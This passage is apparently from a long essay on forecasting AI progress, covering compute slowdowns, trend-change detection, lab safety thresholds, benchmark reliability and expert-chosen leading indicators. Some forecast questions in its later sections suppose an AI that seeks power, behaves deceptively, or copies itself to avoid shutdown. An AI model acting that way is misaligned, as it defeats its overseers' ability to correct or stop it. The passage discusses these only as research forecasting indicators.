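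Someone in 2015 could have started from the same numbers and drawn up the same table, so the table alone doesn't show that the years before 2030 are special. They are special only if the two worlds differ more now than they did before or will afterwards. The bottleneck argument gives a reason to expect this, since extra compute makes an arrival likely only while developers are adding a lot of it. Suppose growth slows and the fast world's chance drops to 8% a year. Starting again from even odds, the expected fall in uncertainty over a year is then only 0.003, and ten such years would reduce the forecaster's uncertainty less than one year at 30%.

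The 21% also depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If the fast world's chance is 15% a year, the probability of being in the fast world after four quiet years is 37%. With the original yearly chance, a forecaster who starts 80% confident in the fast world ends up at 52%.

The pattern is different for people who expect a breakthrough at a particular scale of training. *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (2025) describes a person who spreads probability over a series of dates and "never". When a date passes without success, the person removes it and scales up the remaining probabilities. If the person starts with 10% on each of the next five years and 50% on never, then after four years without success, the fifth year has 17% and never has 83%. The chance of success in the coming year has risen from 10% to 17%, while the chance of ever succeeding has fallen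 from 50% to 17%. The fifth year would then be five times as informative as the first. On this view, the most revealing time is just before the growth in compute ends.

### Time horizons when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what the slow branch would look like. Write *Y* for the time horizon, *C* for training compute, *E* for the compute that researchers use in experiments, and *A* for the multiplier from better algorithms, so that *AC* is effective compute. The model makes three assumptions:

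- The time horizon depends only on effective compute, so *Y* = *F*(*AC*) for some function *F*.
- Algorithms improve at a rate d*A*/d*t* proportional to *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*. More experiments speed up progress, and a positive *β* means that good ideas get harder to find.
- Training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, *g*.

Dividing the algorithm equation by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. That rate is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when algorithms grow at (*λ*/*β*) × *g*. Effective compute then grows at (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*. If a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by *ε* percent, then

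growth rate of *Y* = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*

Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that *ε* was constant too. If *ε* stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute will halve the growth rate of time horizons.

To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in the same family share training algorithms. After they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points. Correcting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute raised this to 95%. The gains flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers did not consider the evidence decisive.

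OpenAI's own spending projections have compute growing at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In a forecast based on these projections, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the simple trend suggests. This delay is longer because the 80% time horizon is always shorter than the 50% one, so more of its growth to one month happens after compute growth slows. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are even longer, and models reach a one-week horizon at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

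Perhaps the most contestable assumption is that algorithmic progress depends on experiments and not on researchers' labour. Adding human researchers to the model barely changes the result: halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could matter more, because the model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms fast enough to drive progress without more hardware.

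### Checking the model against 2026

The projected slowdown begins in 2028, so nobody can check the seven-year delay yet. But the model also implies that AI progress should not speed up unless compute growth does, and researchers can test this now.

Time horizons are no longer much help, because METR's tasks are too easy for the newest models. But METR's shorter doubling times for recent models cast some doubt on the assumption of a constant growth rate.

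Anthropic's internal data are more informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

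In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much extra research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter about equally, researchers without extra experimental compute need a speed-up of four to nine times, the square of that figure. Good ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guessed that the required speed-up was now about ten times. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at around 12 times, though METR treated those informal polls as very weak evidence.

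Labour, then, does seem to have limited algorithmic progress at Anthropic, contrary to the simple version of the compute model. This makes a seven-year delay less likely, but it doesn't show that AI can make up for scarce chips. Under the model, a fall in compute growth from fourfold to 1.56-fold a year would cut progress to about a third of its old rate. Doubling the reduced rate would restore only about two thirds of the old one, and AI researchers with few chips for experiments might not manage that.

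The evidence for the acceleration also has weaknesses. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Infobae notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, where the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Progress could have doubled on easily verified tasks but increased much less on the work whose revenue must eventually pay for the chips.

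### Why the next few years could still disappoint

AI revenue could loosen the limits on growth. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the last five years, and an industry earning trillions from AI could pay for far more factories. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI models, so companies could afford to pay two or three times the present price for it. The date of the fork therefore depends partly on AI revenue, and strong revenue in 2029 would delay it. A forecaster who had saved most of a budget for 2030 would then spend it too early.

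New methods also arrive without warning. In 2024 many people thought progress was stalling, just as developers were learning to train models to reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, and credited reasoning models. Early this year, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the faster pace would fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the method behind those models, took up a sizable share of compute spending. According to 80,000 Hours, it now takes up most training compute, but the Anthropic data point to faster progress. 80,000 Hours expects a new driver of progress every year or two and an advance as fundamental as deep learning about every ten years. If fundamental advances come at random, with about a 10% chance each year, there is a 34% chance of at least one in any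 four years, including the four after 2030. The part of the uncertainty that depends on such discoveries is therefore spread evenly over time.

A slowdown may also be too gradual to notice. 80,000 Hours expects progress to slow over several years. If compute growth fell from fourfold to threefold a year, the compute model would predict that the doubling time would rise from four months to five. It could take several releases to tell this apart from chance variation, so it may not be clear that a period is informative until it is nearly over.

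The most serious problem is that the information may come too late to use. In the first year of the two-world example, about five sixths of the expected fall in uncertainty comes from the possibility that the AI arrives. A year in which it doesn't arrive only lowers the credence in the fast world from 50% to 42%. If a government waits four years to find out which world it is in, there is a 44% chance that it finds out because the AI has arrived, and in the fast world the chance is 76%. By then it is too late to start on safeguards that take two years to build.

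### The first model at a new scale

Some of the most informative evidence comes from single models. Whitfill and colleagues estimated *ε* at about 0.45, so doubling training compute with the same algorithms should lengthen the time horizon by 37%, and a tenfold increase should make it 2.8 times as long. If *ε* has dropped to 0.3 unnoticed, the doubling would add 23%, and the tenfold increase would only double the time horizon. Nobody could tell 23% from 37% with current tests. The difference between 2 and 2.8 is at least large enough to look for, so researchers can learn more from the first model at a new scale than from several models of familiar size.

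In practice the result is rarely so clear. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, it scored about eight points higher on Epoch AI's capability index, a gain that had previously taken around six months. The leading explanation is that Anthropic used a much larger pretraining run, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and that Anthropic might not be able to sustain such a large increase in compute. The size of the apparent acceleration also depended on where the analyst split the data. Growth on the index was 1.9 times as fast after a break at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast after a break one model later.

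Later models helped settle whether Mythos was a one-off. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included in its November assessment, made that hard to believe. The assessment surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

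Anthropic's staff had seen much of this evidence earlier. The Indian Express reports that the unreleased models finished training between July and October. The first was therefore up to four months old when METR published. Testers inside a company learn the most when a large training run ends. Outside forecasters may do better to keep time free for the weeks when developers and evaluators publish reports.

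## When the data can tell one trend from another

Even a well-timed test may not help a forecaster choose between trends if they all predict roughly the same result. Before taking more measurements, a team should estimate how far apart the trends' predictions will be on the day of the test and compare that gap with the test's error.

### Where growth will stop

Growth that starts out exponential often levels off. A common model for this is the logistic curve, which rises like an exponential at first and flattens as it approaches a ceiling *K*. Let *x* = *e*^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)), where *r* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling. The exponential is *E* = *Kx* and the logistic is *L* = *Kx*/(1 + *x*), so

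*L*/*E* = 1/(1 + *x*)

1 − *L*/*E* = *x*/(1 + *x*) = *L*/*K*

A logistic curve falls below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. Suppose time horizons will level off at 160 hours, about a working month. When the best model reaches 16 hours, a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic curve is 10% below the exponential, which would be at 17.8 hours. Nobody could detect that difference with a test whose confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

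Averaging several measurements reduces the error. The table below assumes that a single measurement has a 95% confidence interval that extends a factor of two in each direction, that the errors are independent, and that the early doubling time is four months. The third column gives the smallest number of measurements whose average could rule out the exponential.

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential divided by logistic | Measurements needed | Months until halfway to the ceiling |
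|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 183 | 17 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 44 | 13 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1 | 0 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they apply only if the forecaster already knows the exponential. In practice the forecaster fits it to the same data, which removes most of the gap between the exponential and the logistic curve. Suppose a forecaster has five error-free measurements from a logistic curve, spaced one early doubling time apart, with the last at 10% of the ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line passes within 2% of all five. The forecaster would conclude that growth was exponential, and would estimate a growth rate about 3% below the true initial rate.

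METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to time horizons. It has seen no evidence of slowing, and with data from only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

So extra measurements become worthwhile somewhere between a quarter and a half of the ceiling. The forecaster doesn't know where the ceiling is, but a lengthening doubling time suggests that it is getting closer. A logistic curve grows at a rate of *r*(1 − *L*/*K*), so a doubling time that starts at four months becomes 4.4 months at a tenth of the ceiling, 5.3 at a quarter and eight at a half. A team could measure occasionally while the doubling time holds steady, and more often once it seems to be lengthening.

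### From seven months to four

A change of slope is easier to find than a distant ceiling. According to 80,000 Hours, time horizons doubled every seven months before 2024 and now double every four. After *m* months, the faster trend is ahead of the old one by a factor of

2^(*m*/4 − *m*/7) = 2^(3*m*/28)

This is 1.25 after three months, about 1.6 after six and 2.4 after a year.

In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that the uncertainty for a single model is often a factor of two in both directions, and Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy." A gap of a factor of 1.6 is well within that uncertainty. One model can rule out the old trend only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above that trend. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a lower end of 170. A model with similar errors that was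 exactly on the faster trend would pass this test about 8.5 months after the change, or 11 months with the wider interval for Opus 4.6.

Several models together are more informative than one. By January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure of 196 days. But METR had just revised its tasks. On the old tasks, the estimate was 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure. A forecaster using the old tasks therefore could not have ruled out the long-run trend, even about two years after the supposed change.

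A clear departure from the old trend may mean that progress has sped up for good, or that it jumped once and returned to its old pace. A single jump by a factor of 1.6 looks exactly like six months on the faster trend, so the forecaster has to wait another six months before what the two explanations predict differs by a factor of 1.6.

Epoch AI compared several curves on data since 2023 but could not settle on a growth rate. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which combined a single jump with a trend two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well. More models can help tell the curves apart if they come soon enough after the jump, as Anthropic's unreleased models did. Infobae reports that the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model put the company's acceleration at 1.9 times with those models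 and 1.7 times without them.

### Deciding when to raise the alarm

Statisticians call this kind of problem sequential change detection. The data arrive one at a time, and after each new result the analyst decides whether to raise an alarm. The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for use in industrial inspection. For each new result, the analyst calculates

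*z* = ln(probability of the result if the trend has changed / probability if it has not)

and adds it to a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + *z*)

Each result raises the total if it fits the new trend better than the old one, and lowers it if it fits worse. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a level *h*. Because the total never drops below zero, a long run of ordinary results doesn't delay the alarm after a real change. A higher *h* means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, no other rule with the same false alarm rate can have a much shorter worst-case delay.

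Page's running total works best for a change that takes full effect at once. The effect of a change in slope starts small and grows, so the analyst can keep a separate total for each possible starting date and watch the largest.

For time horizons, suppose that errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. If the two trends are *g* doublings apart and the standard deviation of the error is *σ* doublings, each measurement adds *g*²/(2*σ*²) to the total on average. If the 95% interval extends a factor of two each way, *σ* is about 0.51. The next table shows how many months the alarm would take to go off after the doubling time fell from seven months to four, if evidence built up at its average rate. The odds in the first column are *e*^*h*.

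| Odds that trigger the alarm | Maximum chance of a false alarm, per year of possible starting dates (quarterly tests) | Delay with quarterly tests | Delay with monthly tests | Delay with quarterly tests and half the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 40% | 9 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 100 to 1 | 4% | 12 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.4% | 15 months | 10 months | 9 months |

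The false-alarm column follows from a general result about odds. If nothing has changed, the odds for any one starting date have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 to 1. Quarterly testing adds four starting dates a year and monthly testing adds twelve, so monthly testing triples the maximum false-alarm rate.

In this example, a team that tests quarterly can make false alarms ten times rarer by accepting only three more months of delay. Whether it should depends on how it would respond to an alarm. A threshold of 10 to 1 may be strict enough if the alarm only prompts a closer look, but a company that would halt a training run should probably require stronger evidence.

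### Epoch's acceleration test

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how soon an acceleration would show if researchers combined many benchmarks. Epoch AI's capability index uses their method. It gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, then predicts the model's score as

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

The researchers fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as enough other models link their benchmarks. The abilities of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

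For the acceleration test, the researchers simulated model abilities that rose in a straight line until a chosen date and then two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmarks got harder at a constant rate. Each simulated model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers estimated the abilities from the scores, then fitted a line with one bend to the leading models, estimating the date of the bend from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

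A doubling of the pace was detectable within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time.

Two to three months is much quicker than anything in the table above, partly because the simulated data were richer. The simulations included 40 to 120 models a year, each tested on several benchmarks. The program also raised many more false alarms. When simulated progress was steady, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has sped up, an alarm should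 raise that to only about 40%, even if the program never misses a real acceleration.

On real data, the program put the bend in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2, so the program would not have raised an alarm. The bend's estimated date is several months before reasoning models appeared, so they don't easily explain it. Ho and colleagues describe their detection rule as ad hoc and suggest that methods from sequential testing might improve it. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

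### When a change of slope is the threshold

AI companies' safety policies already address accelerations in AI progress. Anthropic's April 2026 policy sets a threshold at twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, provided that automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase. OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's policy gives no number.

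Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose one rule that fits all three policies, triggered when progress is at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. Three months at five times the pace would add a year of progress beyond the trend, as would doubling the pace for a year. They insist on a baseline from a fixed period, such as 2024. If the baseline kept moving, a steady acceleration would raise it too, and the rule might never be triggered.

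They tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index in April 2026, up from Opus 4.5's 145 in November 2025. The increase works out to 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline of 16.4, so Mythos did not cross the threshold. But each of these rates depends on only two models, and a three-point error in Mythos's score would shift the ratio by about 0.5.

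METR had more data in its November assessment of Anthropic, but the company's own threshold of 2 still lies inside the confidence interval around METR's estimate. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but the benchmark trend alone can't confirm this. A company that waits for an interval entirely above 2 may wait many months after the real crossing, so a company that sets a threshold like this should also specify how sure it has to be that the threshold has been crossed.

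### Bends that come from the test

A trend can appear to bend because the test has changed. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the rate of progress since 2023 rose by 20%, although both estimates used mostly the same models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, which let it compare the two trends. Without those repeat tests, a forecaster who joined old scores to new ones could have mistaken the effect of the revision for faster progress.

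Tests also become unreliable as models approach the limits of what the tests can measure. METR's analysis in March found that excluding the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from almost 12 hours to about seven, while most models' results changed by only 5 to 10%. A few research-engineering tasks caused most of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

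Another error inflates the time horizons of the newest models in particular. Estimates of how long people take on the longest tasks are noisy, and some tasks probably count as the longest only because METR overestimated their times. One correction would shorten the time horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. If older models are unaffected, a 30% correction to the newest model would remove as large a gap between the trends as would open in nearly five months if the doubling time really fell from seven months to four.

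The choice of curve can also distort time horizon estimates. METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this was strictly better than its real performance, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, which moved its 50% point towards longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A forecaster who sees a bend in the trend for one of these horizons should therefore check the other.

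On tests scored as percentages, saturation usually produces a false slowdown, because scores can't go above 100% and so level off even if the models keep improving. A logistic curve may fit such scores very well, but its ceiling reflects the test's maximum score rather than a limit on the models' capabilities.

### An audit of the public evidence

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI capability milestones from public data on 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events up to 12 August 2026. Costa concluded that the data could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions, and published an audit of the data instead.

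The main obstacle was missing data. Costa wanted to relate capability to training compute, and found compute estimates for 43 of the systems and METR time horizons for 26, but only seven systems had both. All the time horizons belonged to closed models, whose weights the companies keep private. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026. The gaps reflect companies' decisions about what to disclose, so an analyst can't treat them as random.

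Costa also compared seven models that METR had measured on both versions of its suite. If one model had twice the time horizon of another on the old version, it had about 2.3 times the horizon on the new one. With seven shared models, an analyst can reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more, and detecting a 10% distortion would take around 31 shared models. MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro spread models out about equally on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, but not in raw percentages.

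Of the 71 substantive measurements in the record, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. They share tasks and methods, so they aren't 52 independent confirmations of a trend.

Costa asks forecasters to say exactly what they are predicting, which version of a test they use and how they link it to earlier versions. Costa also asks them to report the model's tools and computing budget, explain how they handle missing data, show how far their sources depend on one another, and decide in advance how they will check the forecast. When a test has a new version, Costa recommends running it on a set of older models chosen to cover the whole range of scores.

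These problems do less damage to a simple trend of time horizons against release dates than to forecasts of what happens when compute growth slows. The simple trend doesn't need compute figures, and Costa accepts that it may be useful. Whitfill and colleagues lacked data for their comparison of model families, so they estimated most of its time horizons from other benchmarks. Developers may be able to do better with their private records. Costa's percentages describe a hand-picked sample that omits at least four known systems.

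### More measurements or a better test

More frequent testing works best when errors are independent, new models appear often and the test still has enough tasks that those models fail. Even then, the gains shrink quickly. Evidence of a change in slope grows with the cube of the time since the change began, so doubling the number of tests shortens the delay in detecting it by only about a fifth. Halving the error shortens the delay by more than a third.

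The errors in METR's measurements of different models are only partly independent. METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and a team that tests more models on the same tasks repeats much of that error. Suppose each measurement has a factor-of-two error, and the shared tasks account for half of the variance. However many models the team tests, the error can't fall below a factor of about 1.6, which equals the gap between the two trends after six months. METR (2026) notes that comparisons between models are slightly more precise because their results are correlated. This probably helps less with the newest models, whose scores depend on long tasks that older models almost never complete.

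A team with a saturated test should spend its next month of staff time on harder tasks, better human timings or retesting older models. If the test isn't saturated and its errors are mostly random, running it more times is simpler.

Neither option helps before the trends separate. If compute growth doesn't slow until about 2028, as Whitfill and colleagues forecast, running a perfect test every day in 2027 would give almost the same results whether or not the slowdown was coming.

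## Leading indicators: which early signs are worth watching

Anyone who wants to know in 2027 whether AI progress will slow in 2028 has to watch something that changes earlier than time horizons do. Chip orders and data-centre construction are better candidates, because companies have to buy computing power before they can train models with it. Forecasters call a measurement a leading indicator if it changes before the outcome they care about, early enough for people to act.

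How early a sign must appear depends on how long the response takes. If a company needs six months to build safeguards, a sign that appears three months before a model crosses the threshold comes too late. The indicator should also be easy to measure, because a team can't keep checking something that takes two weeks each time, and hard for people with a stake in the result to distort. Finally, it has to look different in the futures that the forecaster is trying to tell apart, which is the easiest requirement to forget.

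### Striking signs that teach nothing

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a fast future, in which AI can do most remote work by 2030, and a slow one, in which it can't. The likelihood ratio of a sign is its probability in the fast future divided by its probability in the slow one. When the sign appears, the forecaster multiplies the odds on the fast future by this ratio. The table uses invented probabilities to compare three signs that might appear next year. The last column uses the variance measure of uncertainty, which starts at 0.25.

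| Sign | Chance in the fast future | Chance in the slow future | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the fast future if the sign appears | Belief if it doesn't | Expected fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves another famous theorem | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| AI runs a small business at a profit for six months | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% | 32% | 0.054 |
| A large company replaces all its office staff with AI | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 98% | 49% | 0.006 |

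A model's proof of the theorem would make headlines, but it wouldn't help a forecaster tell which of the two futures is more likely. Computers can check proofs, and in either future a model could be superb at problems whose solutions computers can check.

Replacing a whole office would be nearly conclusive evidence, but it probably won't happen next year in either future. The forecaster should expect to learn roughly nine times as much from watching the small business, even though its likelihood ratio is much lower.

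### Asking experts what would change their minds

One way to find informative signs is to interview people who know the subject. In *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on short-term questions. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would shift the estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The interviews took about an hour, and the researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose suggestion became one of the most valuable questions.

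A separate team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these quick answers, and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a short list of 13 questions, including two popular ones from Metaculus. The superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each of the 13, and 11 experts each answered three or six of them, chosen at random. In a later survey, the superforecasters rated two others from the original 75 and another eight popular questions from forecasting platforms.

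Call the forecaster's starting probability of extinction *p*. For each question, the forecaster estimated the chance of a "yes", *q*, and the probability of extinction after a "yes", *p*₁. These imply the probability after a "no", which is *p*₀ = (*p* − *qp*₁)/(1 − *q*). The question's score is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer should remove:

[*H*(*p*) − *qH*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*)*H*(*p*₀)] / *H*(*p*)

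Here *H*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Scores range from 0% for a question whose answer couldn't change the forecaster's mind to 100% for one whose answer would settle the matter.

| Event | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
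| AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Developers or experts find that a leading AI behaved deceptively in a costly incident | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
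| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence (from Metaculus) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods and services a year on its own | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

Both groups ranked AI shutting people out of ordinary life first among the 2030 questions, but one superforecaster accounts for most of that group's score. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gives a score of 25% under the formula. The other seven superforecasters' scores must have averaged only about 0.5%.

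The experts learned far more from distant questions. Those resolving between 2040 and 2070 scored 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. Knowing whether anyone has aligned a highly capable system by 2070 would help an expert judge whether AI will be safe, but that answer will come too late to guide decisions now.

Superforecasters rated the 2030 questions from the interviews nine times as informative, on average, as popular questions with similar dates (*p* = 0.025). Platform users often pick questions because they are interesting in themselves, and the popular questions about AI-made films and chess-playing language models both scored 0.00%.

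The ranking within the table is much less certain. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant within either group. The quick screening also worked badly for the experts. The question about AI purchases was drawn at random from the low-ranked ones, yet it finished second among the experts' 2030 questions. Some of the roughly 60 questions that nobody rated carefully may therefore be better than those in the table. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, because the full process took so much work.

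### How little the best questions would settle

If two groups disagree about AI risk, an early sign could in principle show which is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* summarises the 2024 study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which looked for such signs. The researchers brought together 11 domain experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, argued and proposed questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds.

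The two groups barely converged. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the participants' estimates, learning the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or 5%.

One strong indicator was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The worried group would be somewhat less concerned if several more years of progress passed without one. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds.

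Economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities did little to separate the worried group from the sceptics. This makes sense, because both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (medians of 88% and 90%). They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and a jump in benchmark scores in 2027 would be compatible with either date.

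Predicting when a company's models will cross a capability threshold is easier than predicting extinction. Benchmark scores and time horizons bear directly on the threshold date, even if they are little help in predicting extinction. The best indicator for one decision can be nearly useless for another, so a team should identify the decision it needs to make before choosing indicators.

### Can language models find the signs?

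Language models could suggest indicators much faster than interviews can. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested how good the models' suggestions are, using 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and wrote a new yes-or-no question that should resolve within a set 30-day window. A separate model searched the news for the answer to the new question and the time it became known. The researchers then compared the Polymarket question's average price in the 24 hours before that time with its average in the 24 hours after.

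If the price moves from *p* to *p*′, the new question scores

*p*′ log₂(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*))

bits. When market prices are well calibrated, the average score equals the expected fall in entropy. The researchers therefore don't need to know what the price would have done if the answer had been different.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.016 bits, which is like moving a price from 50% to about 57%. Choosing an hour at random scored 0.007 bits, like a move from 50% to 55%, and choosing the hour with the largest move in hindsight scored 0.129 bits, like a move from 50% to about 71%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing, but the other five models did not reliably do so. Today's best models are newer and would probably score higher, since scores closely tracked Epoch AI's capability index (*r* = 0.90).

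Small differences in wording mattered a great deal. For a question about whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre, Opus's indicator was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest and charge one. Police arrested two suspects on 25 October, and the market moved by 0.135 bits. Formal charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted, and the market moved by only 0.002 bits. A team watching for dangerous AI abilities could make the same mistake by waiting for a company's official announcement when the evidence is already public.

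Opus's questions also helped other models forecast. When Dai and colleagues gave three of them the answers, the models' average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's questions helped much less, perhaps because many were about statements of intent rather than actions.

These results concern events within a month, and unrelated news may have caused some of the price moves. The results don't show that a model can pick signs in 2026 that will matter for AI in 2030. For now, a sensible use of models is to draft many candidate signs for forecasters to rate, as in *Conditional Trees*.

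### Comparing the indicators that already exist

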